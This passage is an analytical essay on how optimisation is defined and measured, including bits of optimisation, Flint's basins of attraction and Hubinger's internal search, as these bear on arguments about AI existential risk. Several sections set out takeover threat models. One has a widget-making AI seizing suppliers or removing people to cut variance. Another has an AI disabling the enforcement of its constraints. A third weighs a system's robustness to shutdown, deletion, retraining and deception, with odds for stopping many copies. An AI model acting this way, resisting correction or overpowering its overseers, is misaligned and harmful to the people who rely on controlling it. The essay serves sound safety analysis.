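The island machine knows exactly what each plan will do. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that no real system could know this. The paper accepts Russell's claim for textbook problems but doubts that it holds for an agent in the world. It also reports a failed search for the claim in a standard textbook. It argues that an agent in the world can't freely try out states, because some changes are permanent, so an intelligent agent would learn more before doing anything it couldn't undo.

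This is a good reason to expect delay. Suppose that covering the farmland immediately scores 10, while surveying it for a year first lowers the score by 1. The survey has a 5 per cent chance of finding another use for the land that scores 50. Waiting then has an expected score of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 49 = 11, so the machine waits. But 19 times out of 20 it finds no better use and covers the farmland after the survey.

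The post accepts that caution probably wouldn't make human survival more likely. An AI could kill everyone and store human DNA in case it needed people again. Learning also uses resources, and one commenter pointed out that an AI worried about distant threats might take a large share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope.

Uncertainty also makes saturating objectives less safe than they appear. In *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an AI makes widgets. If it simply maximises their number, it will prefer taking over the world and making 10⁶⁰ widgets to running an efficient factory that makes 15. A target of exactly 15 seems to remove the problem. Suppose the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected utility is then

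−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

An ordinary factory that makes 15 widgets on average makes the second term zero. But the AI can still gain by reducing the variance, perhaps by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

The strength of this incentive depends on the numbers. If ordinary production has a standard deviation of 2 widgets, the variance lowers the AI's expected utility by 4 units, so a perfect takeover gains it at most 4. A failed takeover that ended production would lower its utility by 15² = 225. The AI therefore does better to run the factory normally if a takeover has more than about a 1.8 per cent chance of failing in this way, but it still has an incentive to seize control when success is almost certain. An AI that maximises widgets without limit would accept much worse odds, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10⁶⁰ widgets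 is worth far more to it than a certain 15.

### What the theory takes as given

All these calculations start with a known objective. Optimisation theory covers how to find the best x for a given function, but not where the function came from. In parameter fitting, the trainer chooses the function. The doom argument depends on the claim that the finished system's objective omits or distorts something people value, and only evidence about training can support that claim.

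Optimisation theory also takes the feasible set as given. The islanders could protect themselves by adding the constraint y ≥ 4, which would make the best plan 6 square kilometres of panels and 4 of farmland. A plan that breaks a constraint doesn't count as a solution in mathematics, but an actual rule against building on farmland limits the machine only if someone can enforce it. If the machine can disable the enforcement, its real feasible set is larger than the one its designers wrote down. Whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity is a question about what belongs in its feasible set, and the answer depends on physics, engineering and politics.

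The theory also doesn't show that a trained AI system solves optimisation problems. Training is an optimisation problem, and the trained model is a candidate solution to it, just as a tin is a candidate solution to the factory's problem of using as little metal as possible. Even the best solution to an optimisation problem need not solve such problems itself.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that in the most useful modern reinforcement learning methods, reward is a tool for controlling how strongly each update changes the network. In the simplest methods, for example, doubling the reward for an action doubles the resulting change to the weights. The procedure can work even if nothing inside the model represents reward. The paper rejects the common description of the model as trying to maximise the rewards its actions earn, at least as a general account.

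Unlike a tin, however, a trained model can act, and its actions may still push some quantity very high. The island results would apply to any system that reliably chose high-scoring plans, whether it found them by internal search or by following a huge set of rules. Grace accepts that utility maximisation is well defined, but finding out whether a particular model is a utility maximiser requires evidence about how it behaves or how it works inside.

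## Measuring optimisation by the improbability of the outcome

Given a preference ordering and a baseline distribution P, Yudkowsky's 2008 measure gives an outcome x this score in *bits of optimisation*:

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely if nobody intervenes, and a system brings about the second-best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so chance would do as well a quarter of the time, and the system scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means that chance would do as well half as often. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since a result that chance would equal once in a million tries scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that randomly shuffling the letters of a book into a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion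 tries.

Equal steps towards a goal can add different numbers of bits. In his *draft introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair gives the example of someone who wants as many heads as possible from three coins. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because half of all results have at least two heads.

Even a random pick from the eight outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average. Altair therefore prefers to measure the change between two states by subtracting the earlier state's score from the later one's. Moving from the fourth-best outcome to the second-best counts as 1 bit, and moving back counts as −1.

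### Choosing the ordering

Altair points out in *Draft: Detecting optimization* that any process, like the boulder on its hillside, could count as strongly optimising for whatever state it ends in. If someone tosses a fair coin 30 times, an ordering that ranks the resulting sequence above all others credits the coin with 30 bits of optimisation.

Yudkowsky answers that positing an optimiser must shorten the description of what happens. Suppose a town has 1,024 streets and an observer records where a car stops after each of 20 journeys. Naming one street takes 10 bits, so the plain record takes 200. If the car always stops at the station, the observer can instead write that the driver wants to get there. Suppose this statement takes 30 bits, including 10 to name the station. The destinations then need almost no further description, which saves about 170 bits. After only one journey, the statement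 would have saved nothing, because the plain record would have taken 10 bits. Positing an optimiser doesn't shorten the description of the 30 coin tosses either, because stating a preference for that exact sequence takes as many bits as writing it down.

Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. But if the driver's car breaks down and the driver finishes the journey by bus, a rule about where the car stops will fail, while the driver's destination can still be predicted from the goal. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this test depends on the observer, because a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as it would the parts of a machine, without mentioning goals.

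To pass these tests, an ordering needs repeated observations behind it or, as with Stockfish, a prediction made in advance.

A high score can still mislead people about whether an optimiser is present. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter compared inferring an optimiser from the score alone to misusing p-values. To judge whether an optimiser was present, an observer needs to know how probable the outcome is both with and without one.

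### Choosing the baseline

Readers discussed the baseline at length in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. In one example, a robot tidies a room and scores 11 bits if the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the owner would have tidied the room half the time, the robot scores only 1 bit. A third baseline treats every arrangement of the room's contents as equally likely. With 100 objects, 100 possible places for each and only one tidy arrangement, the robot then scores 664 bits for the same work.

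Yudkowsky allows the baseline to be a simple count of the possible outcomes, but the score then depends on how someone lists them. One commenter proposed a list with a single outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. With a million outcomes, anyone who prefers the laws to hold scores 19.9 bits for doing nothing. The commenter concluded that the baseline should reflect what would have happened anyway.

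Demski objects that this measure is hard to define without already knowing where the optimiser is. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. If the visitor thought arrival 99 per cent likely, the friend would score about 0.01 bits. To give the friend a high score, the visitor has to imagine the friend turning at random, ignoring the friend's competence but keeping everything else they know about the city and the car. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would have to include a way to detect agents. If so, the measure can be used to confirm that a suspected optimiser is one, but not to find optimisers.

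Demski's own proposal lets observers keep their honest beliefs. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as optimising for a goal if she would copy his choice, once she learned it, when pursuing that goal herself. Altair objected that children are agents even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski replied that children pursuing their own goals often surprise adults, and that an observer can also judge children from a more limited point of view.

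Another critic worried that people who fully understood a system would have to stop calling it an optimiser, because nothing it did would surprise them. Altair replied that the measure is Bayesian by design. The score measures how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed no optimiser was present. Learning that there is one removes the surprise but doesn't make the system any less of an optimiser. More knowledge can even raise the score. In the robot example, if the owner learns that the room's chance of being tidy without the robot was 1 in 1,048,576, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 20.

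*Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* argues more broadly that any concept defined by probabilities inherits their subjectivity. Experiments can reduce the problem. The owner could set up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and compare the results. Developers could do the same with an AI system in a simulated environment. But nobody can rerun the Earth's history to find out how probable an outcome would have been without a superintelligence.

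Some systems also move up an ordering by default. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair proposes subtracting the average gain over many starting conditions from the gain in the case at hand. Suppose a ball can start at any of eight heights in a valley and always rolls to the bottom. A ball that starts at the fourth-lowest height gains 2 bits. The average gain over all eight heights is 1.91 bits, so this ball's *counterfactual optimisation* is only 0.09 bits. The correction works well for objects that merely do what everything around them does, but someone still has to choose which starting conditions to average over.

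### Luck, effort and cost

In a lottery with 14 million tickets and one winner, the winner scores 23.7 bits by luck alone. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel avoid this by scoring an action on the average number of bits over its possible outcomes. Buying a ticket then scores less than two millionths of a bit.

In another objection from the same discussion, a reader imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher every time, so averaging doesn't answer the objection. The reader wanted a measure of how hard an outcome is for a particular agent in a particular place, since a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert.

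A machine that reliably ends the world is dangerous even if it does so with no effort, but the ease of pressing the button still matters for prediction. A person who scores 40 bits by pressing a button will probably not score 40 more after someone hides the button. One of the first comments on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also help people to reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single domain.

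The measure does not account for the resources used, so it cannot measure efficiency. Critics complained that it leaves out the number of trials, so a program that mindlessly tests every option gets the maximum score. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) discusses this problem and offers a partial answer. If the score is assigned to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available, a program that runs out of time before finding anything scores zero.

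Blind search, which tries n random options and keeps the best, scores about log₂ n bits. A computer that tests a billion options a second for a year makes about 3 × 10¹⁶ tests and so scores about 55 bits, and each extra bit doubles the time. Unless someone has supplied the answers, a system that reliably scores several hundred bits on new problems must therefore exploit some structure in them, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

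Even then, the score doesn't measure how difficult the problem was. One participant in the 2012 discussion compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If each problem has one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, solving either scores 100 bits. A simple program can do the subtraction, but nobody knows an efficient method that always solves the logical problem. Altair suggests reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. This would separate fast systems from slow ones, but it still wouldn't account for how much computing they use.

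The number of bits also doesn't measure how good the result is. Suppose the options have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. On a different problem, nearly all of the gain might come from the last bit.

### Adding utilities

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would do for optimisation what Shannon's did for information, while taking account of utilities. They give an example in which ranking the outcomes is not enough. Three outcomes are equally likely in the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 scores −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits. An even gamble between 0 and 4 scores either 0 or 1.58 bits, for an average of 0.79. The gamble scores higher, although its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the guaranteed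 outcome.

The same thing happens in the example of the drive to the railway station. If the baseline is choosing a road by rolling a die, taking the motorway scores about 1.53 bits on average and taking the ring road scores 0.74. The motorway scores higher for both drivers, even though the one who minds every minute equally does better on the ring road.

A measure that uses utilities can give different scores for the same preferences, because multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences unchanged. Altair once proposed dividing the gain in expected utility by the baseline's expected utility. On this measure, guaranteeing the outcome worth 3 scores about 0.29, but adding 100 to all three utilities reduces the score to 0.007.

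MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried weighting each outcome's baseline probability by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The outcome worth 4 then scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 that never happens raises the score to 1.58. With such additions, the score under their formula approaches Yudkowsky's, rather than falling towards zero as they say in their post. Either way, an impossible outcome shouldn't change the score so much.

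Later in 2023 they set out six formal conditions that a good measure should meet:

- A small change in the probabilities or utilities produces only a small change in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
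- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If someone chooses at random between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Their Proposition 1 states that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is the expected value of a rescaled version of the utility function, shifted so that the baseline scores zero. (The result needs at least two outcomes to differ in utility, since the conditions conflict when all outcomes are equally good.)

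In the proof, the averaging condition implies that each outcome has its own score and that an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Because actions with higher expected utility must score higher, the outcome scores have to rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the scores must then be the original utilities apart from their scale and an added constant. The condition that the baseline scores zero fixes the constant, so only the scale is undetermined.

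One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the example with three outcomes, the baseline's expected utility is about 2.33 and the gap is 4. Guaranteeing the outcome worth 3 scores about 0.17, and the even gamble scores −0.08. The measure ranks the two actions correctly, but so does expected utility itself. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had also hoped for an "interesting" measure, one that would lead to insights that utility functions alone do not. They took the proposition as fairly strong evidence that no measure meeting all six conditions would be interesting in this sense.

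One reader doubted the conditions themselves. For someone trying to maximise their income, a menial job may pay better than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the reader saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimisation. Another participant replied that people may want to credit only useful optimisation. The disagreement suggests that a single number cannot measure both how hard an outcome is to achieve and how desirable it is.

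### The least change that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure is the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action did. If the action changes the world more than necessary, the extra change does not increase the measure.

The size of the change is the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions P and Q is

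D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

summed over all outcomes x that have some probability under P. It equals the average number of extra bits that someone needs to record outcomes drawn from P when using a code designed for Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and D(P‖Q) usually differs from D(Q‖P). Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity to measure how far training has moved a language model.

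When an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest value of D(p‖p′), where p is the baseline distribution and p′ is any distribution with at least the action's expected utility. If the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 each have a baseline probability of 1/3, an action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 raises expected utility to 3. D(p‖p′) is smallest when p′ gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the action scores about 0.14 bits.

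An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, based on the smallest change that would restore the baseline's expected utility. The even gamble scores about −0.02. The measure therefore ranks these two actions correctly, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that it meets every condition except averaging.

But the order of the two distributions in the formula causes a problem. Suppose success and failure are equally likely in the baseline, and an action makes success certain. The only distribution that does as well gives failure a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero:

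D(p‖p′) = ½ log₂(½ ÷ 1) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 0) = ∞.

On Yudkowsky's measure, the same certain success scores 1 bit. On Garrabrant's measure, raising the probability of success to 99 per cent scores about 2.3 bits, and raising it to 99.9999 per cent scores about 9. Most of the higher score therefore comes from removing the last small chance of failure. Garrabrant's measure is also lopsided, because an action that makes failure certain scores only −1 bit.

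Reversing the order in the positive part solves this problem. D(p′‖p) is 1 bit when success is certain, and in general it gives a guaranteed best outcome the same score as Yudkowsky's measure does. Guaranteeing the outcome worth 3 then scores about 0.12 bits. But the reversed version still depends on the baseline, and it doesn't give individual outcomes scores that average to the action's score.

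### Utility as a code length

John Wentworth found a different way to connect utilities with bits. Suppose that someone assigns each outcome x the probability

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where u(x) is its utility and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for q uses log₂ Z − u(x) bits to record outcome x, so outcomes with higher utility have shorter descriptions. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the average length of the description.

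For outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the code lengths are about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Bringing about the best outcome instead of the worst shortens the description by 4 bits, which is the difference in utility. Doubling all the utilities doubles the saving to 8 bits, although the preferences haven't changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that Wentworth's equivalence is exact but does not yield a useful measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

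Wentworth instead used description length to give an objective a concrete interpretation. The average description length equals the unpredictability of the outcome plus the KL divergence of the actual distribution from q, a particular model of the world. A utility maximiser can be seen as minimising this length, and therefore as making the world more predictable and more like the model. This interpretation doesn't show how strongly any system pursues its objective.

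One commenter suggested that real systems may choose better options more often without always choosing the best. A system's utilities would then have a scale, set by how much better an option has to be before the system strongly favours it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's side asked where this scale would come from, and the answer depends on the particular system.

Altair thinks the search for a utility-based measure confuses optimisation with agency. In his view, a system only has to move up an ordering to optimise, while an agent also needs utilities. He expects the most dangerous AI systems to be agents, but studies optimisation first because it is the simpler concept. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* takes a similar approach but accepts that an ordering shows only whether a system is moving up. Comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically also requires a probability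 distribution or a utility function.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that this limitation is serious. An ordering alone often can't rank two systems with uncertain results, just as it couldn't settle the drivers' choice of road. The ranking can also depend on the date chosen, since one system may be ahead after a month and the other after a year. Someone could convert each state into bits and add them up over time, but then the systems are maximising a numerical reward, which requires more than an ordering. The choice of date matters less than usual for human extinction, because extinction is permanent.

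### Claims that bits can support

A score in bits can support the claim that one system is better than another at a stated task, as long as both scores use the same ordering and baseline. High scores across many new problems can also rule out luck and blind search. These are claims about capability, and researchers can test them on existing systems.

We cannot infer how strongly a network will steer the world from the number of bits of optimisation in its training. Suppose training takes a network from guessing to labelling 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs without a mistake. If the baseline is tossing a coin for each photograph, the result scores 1,000 bits on the trainer's ordering. Yudkowsky's formula can also measure steering, but with a different state space, ordering and baseline, and no general rule converts bits of parameter fitting into bits of steering.

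A bit score also isn't enough to support the claim that strong optimisation destroys what people value, because it uses the AI's ordering of outcomes, which may leave out most of what people care about. A robot that ranks outcomes only by mess scores the same 11 bits whether it puts the books on a shelf or burns them in the garden. A system with a low score can therefore still be dangerous, and one with a high score can be harmless, since Stockfish can win thousands of games without hurting anyone.

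Bits do limit the harm that one kind of optimiser can cause. Suppose a system picks at random from its top-ranked outcomes, in proportion to their baseline probabilities, and those outcomes have a combined baseline probability of 1 in 2ᵇ. It can multiply the probability of any disaster by at most 2ᵇ. If the disaster had a baseline chance of one in a million, 10 bits could raise it to about 0.1 per cent and 20 bits could make it certain. Stronger optimisation allows more harm, but whether the harm occurs depends on how highly the AI ranks the disaster. The limit doesn't apply to a system that chooses among the top outcomes in some other way.

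Thermodynamics doesn't imply that optimising one part of the world must wreck another. Yudkowsky notes that forcing a switch of unknown position into the desired one requires releasing one bit of entropy elsewhere, for example as waste heat. At room temperature the minimum heat is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, far too little to harm anyone. Any serious damage would have to come from the particular resources and methods that an AI used.

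The relevant baseline for the claim that humans couldn't stop a superintelligence is a world in which people actively oppose the outcome. This baseline is easy to construct in chess. A player who moves at random almost never beats a grandmaster, so a program that reliably beats one scores many bits against real opposition. Both the baseline and the ordering of outcomes are unknown for a superintelligence. Someone who assigns it a thousand bits in advance is assuming that it would overcome human resistance, and needs separate evidence that it could.

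## Optimisation as a physical tendency towards a target

A score in bits compares an outcome with what would have happened without the optimiser. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint instead looks at whether a system keeps heading for the same result when something disturbs it. An optimising system tends towards a small set of configurations, called its *target set*, from a larger set called its *basin of attraction*, where a configuration describes the whole system at one moment. One reviewer pointed out that Flint's definition need not mention disturbances, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin just gives it a new starting point.

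The program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent has all these parts. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program runs, the next guess is 2.916, and later ones fall towards 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

The basin does not include every starting guess, though Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible start. With a step size of 0.001, the program finds the positive root from any guess between 0 and about 15.9. But a guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and a guess of 30 leads to −78, then to about 1,800, then to ever larger numbers.

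Flint suggests several ways to compare optimising systems. One is how much of the basin the target takes up. Another is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles the memory that holds its program. *Retargetability* depends on how small a change would give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory can make it put a vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will redirect a rolling ball. Someone would have to edit the DNA in all of a tree's cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

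### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint was partly responding to the AI researcher Daniel Filan, whose *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* criticised definitions that compare the world with and without a system. A bottle cap keeps in far more water than would otherwise stay there, yet it is only a rigid object designed for the purpose. Yudkowsky's test already excludes the cap, because calling it a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than calling it an optimiser. Filan's liver is much harder to describe, and his bank balance would be far lower without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising that balance.

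Such comparisons can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later realised in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. If a robot tidies a room while a spare robot waits outside, ready to take over, the room would be just as tidy without the first robot.

Flint's definition excludes the capped bottle. If someone moves a water molecule outside, it doesn't go back in, so the system never converges on anything smaller than the set it started in. One reviewer imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would end up in the bottle, and the room would count as an optimising system. (An unpowered cap like this would break the second law of thermodynamics, but a pump could do the same job.)

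Flint argues that the question of whether the liver does the optimising has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and the liver is one of many parts it needs. Some systems divide fairly neatly into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, as with a robot and the vase it moves. Flint calls this property *duality* and treats it as a matter of degree, so his definition doesn't require it.

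### Easy cases and awkward ones

The definition counts the crew building a house as an optimising system, as ordinary usage does. A room with a thermostat also qualifies. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater supplies up to 2,000 watts. The heater can keep the room at 20°C as long as the air outside is at least 0°C. If someone opens a window and doubles the heat loss, the air outside has to be at least 10°C. The system corrects errors, and turning the dial gives it a new target, though some people may hesitate to call this optimisation.

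A tree also counts as an optimising system, because it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. Flint answers the objection that a tree has no intentions by saying that most optimising systems have no central mind, and that people expect one because they picture themselves as having one.

The definition counts a ball rolling into a valley as optimising, though few people would. Flint accepts this but calls it weak optimisation, because a barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Altair makes a similar concession in his *draft introduction to optimization*. A space probe that lands in a crater will roll to the bottom almost regardless of its design, but a rocket bringing samples back to Earth needs very specific parts to get off the ground.

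Another reviewer thought the concession went too far, because the definition then puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI. The reviewer held that an agent also has to learn, and that it can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in.

The human body is a hard case because what it counts as optimising for depends on the period considered. Over a day, a healthy body returns to about 37°C after exercise or a cold swim. Over 150 years, it ends up dead from every starting point, and medicine only delays this, yet nobody thinks that bodies optimise for death. Flint allows for a time limit, so a system counts if it tends towards its target up to some time T. A reader of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which applies Flint's ideas to a simple simulated world, gave another answer, that there are too many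 ways to be dead for death to be a small target.

Flint says the same about matter approaching thermodynamic equilibrium. If 100 gas molecules can each be in either half of a box, about 96 per cent of the possible arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules in each half. The equilibrium arrangements therefore make up nearly the whole basin, so the gas is at most a very weak optimising system.

A program that solves a problem in one algebraic step raises the opposite difficulty. To minimise (x − 3)², it can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and get x = 3 directly. This is optimisation in the ordinary sense, but the program has no running guess to correct, and if someone changes a number halfway through the algebra, the answer will be wrong. Flint agrees that his definition departs from common usage here and says he is interested in processes that correct errors. One reader tried to include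 the program by arguing that it replaces whatever was in its output memory with the right answer. Another replied that every deterministic program with an output would then qualify.

Flint's definition also has trouble with open-ended goals. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no set of target states, since any speed could be higher. Flint could replace the target with an ordering of states, but he worries that every system would then count as optimising under some ordering. This gap matters because the doom argument often concerns machines whose goal is to get as much of something as possible.

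### Choosing what to count

The answers about death and gases depend on what counts as a configuration. If an observer records only the number of molecules in the left half of the box, 21 of the 101 configurations lie between 40 and 60, so equilibrium makes up about 21 per cent of the basin instead of 96 per cent. If an observer records only whether a body is alive, death is one of two configurations.

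Counting every arrangement of atoms would avoid this choice, but it would also exclude most of Flint's examples. One reader pointed out that when a mushroom grows in a sealed container, total entropy rises, so there are more ways to arrange the atoms afterwards than before. Entropy also rises when the ball rolls into the valley, because the ball can come to rest only by warming the valley slightly. The ball's target is small only if the observer records the ball's position and ignores the heat.

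An observer can also enlarge the basin at will. A program that sets a 32-digit binary number to zero maps about four billion starting configurations to one. With 64 digits, the basin is four billion times larger, though the task is hardly more difficult.

A detailed published review of the essay found no criteria for how large the basin and target should be, or for their relative size. The reviewer also showed that redefining the system can change whether it counts as an optimising system. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. But air resistance will eventually bring most satellites down, so they do tend towards a target if the target is wreckage on the ground. If a satellite has a rocket motor to correct its course, the target can again be the orbit, with air resistance as the disturbance.

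### Exact definitions in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Within this world, *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines robustness exactly. Let p be a finite pattern of live cells, c a context (the rest of the grid) and c(p) the grid with p placed in that context. Then p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if

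for every c in C, the grid that starts as c(p) eventually has property P.

The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this holds. For example, an "eater" is a small pattern that destroys gliders, which are groups of cells that travel across the grid. If the context contains only gliders heading for the eater, eventually only the eater remains on the grid. A block of four live cells is more like the bottle cap, since it stays put until something hits it.

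A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change makes the pattern robust for that goal across the same set of contexts. A "glider gun" produces gliders, and rotating it can send them into any quarter of the grid, so the gun is retargetable for four goals.

But "small" still has no definition. Possible measures include the number of cells, the area they cover and the length of the shortest description, and none has proved clearly right. An early version also counted the empty grid as an optimising system, because sparse groups of cells placed on it die out. That example was dropped because such groups also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have counted as an optimising system.

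The definitions also suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict. People can build a general-purpose computer out of live cells and give it a new goal by changing its input. Something else on the grid might also change that input, so the computer isn't robust in contexts where this happens.

### Optimising systems and optimisers

Developers who want to know whether a particular AI model is dangerous need to be able to attribute optimisation to a part of the world. Dovetail's page *Optimization* therefore distinguishes an *optimising system*, which moves up a given ordering of states, from an *optimiser*, which is a region of such a system to which people can attribute the movement.

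A companion page, *Optimizer*, offers a test. If two states differ only in one region, and one leads to optimisation while the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the region is an optimiser. A thermostat passes, because swapping it for a piece of wood stops the room from returning to 20°C. Unfortunately, Filan's liver also passes, because swapping it for a piece of wood would end his earnings. Dovetail says that the test may not be sufficient for a different reason, because several parts may contribute in a way that no test of single parts reveals.

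Dovetail applies the terms "robustness" and "retargetability" only to optimisers. Robustness in this sense is how much an optimiser's surroundings can change before it fails.

### Robust to what?

Flint's definition helps to make precise the doom argument's claim that humans couldn't stop a superintelligence. Let s be the state of the world once the system is running, B the basin of states from which the world ends in disaster, and a(s) the state that results if people take action a. The claim is that a(s) lies in B for every action a available to them. One available action that takes the world out of B would refute it, although people would still have to find that action and use it in time.

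A commenter on Flint's essay restated the case for AI risk by arguing that as AI systems become more general, they will recover from more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to turn them off. If such a system is heading for a target nobody wanted, the commenter argued, the result is likely to be bad. A commenter on Filan's post illustrated the same idea with a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms. An ordinary cap stays on until someone unscrews it, but people couldn't expect to get this one off.

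But robustness to one disturbance doesn't imply robustness to another. Stockfish can respond to any legal move, but it stops if someone unplugs the computer. Flint notes that adding a robot to the valley makes the system more robust to barriers but more fragile in another way, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. But Flint thinks it quite feasible to build AI that recovers from damage to its own hardware.

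In the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one reply says that a system is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target whatever the starting conditions and obstacles. No physical system can overcome every obstacle, so a claim of robustness needs a list. For a superintelligence, the list would have to include at least these:

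- cutting off its electricity or network access, at one site or everywhere at once
- deleting its weights, or retraining it towards another objective
- withdrawing the money, labour and supplies it depends on
- giving it false information about its situation
- destroying its hardware by force
- using other AI systems against it

Each entry also needs a size and a date, since deleting one copy of a model on its first day is much easier than deleting every copy a year later. Suppose people have a 95 per cent chance of shutting down each copy, independently of the others, and any surviving copy can carry on alone. Their chance of stopping every copy is about 60 per cent if there are ten, but only 0.6 per cent if there are a hundred. People may also combine several actions, or use knowledge of the system's weak points to choose them.

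The physical size of a disturbance is a poor guide to how much it matters. Another commenter noted that flicking an off switch is a tiny change to the world. To explain why this matters more than moving a chair, we have to know which part of the world is doing the optimising, and Flint's definition was meant to avoid that question.

Retargetability matters because developers want a system that withstands accidents and attacks but still accepts a new objective from them. According to the doom argument, a capable system would protect its existing objective. Flint's definition doesn't imply this, since a robot can be very good at moving a vase and still accept a new destination.

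Developers can test parts of the list on existing systems, for example by cutting a network connection halfway through a task and checking whether the system finds another way to finish. Such tests are much riskier with a system that might really be unstoppable. Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to an algorithm's inner workings without running it, because one purpose of defining optimisation is to avoid running systems that do it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

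## Goal-directedness and search inside an AI system

Under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through options, such as outputs or plans, and scores them against an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition does not depend on what the system achieves in the world.

Two programs that play noughts and crosses illustrate the definition. One works out every way the game could continue from each legal move and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the same move in a table that someone prepared in advance. The programs play identically, but only the first is an optimiser under this definition.

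The difference matters when conditions change. If someone enlarges the board and updates the rules, the searching program can look for wins on the new board, but the table has no entries for the new board. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect an AI system that computes its actions from an objective to keep pursuing that objective in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that training might produce such systems. Researchers had already designed a network, TreeQN, to search through possible futures, and others had trained networks that learned optimisation algorithms. But Hubinger and colleagues admit that they are assuming search leads to a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A navigation device searches for a route on every trip, but the driver sets each destination and the device has no lasting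 objective of its own. Grace's tidying robot, by contrast, pursues a goal without searching.

The definition also doesn't give Filan the test he wanted, because it doesn't specify how to recognise a search or an explicit objective in a network's billions of weights.

### Selection and control

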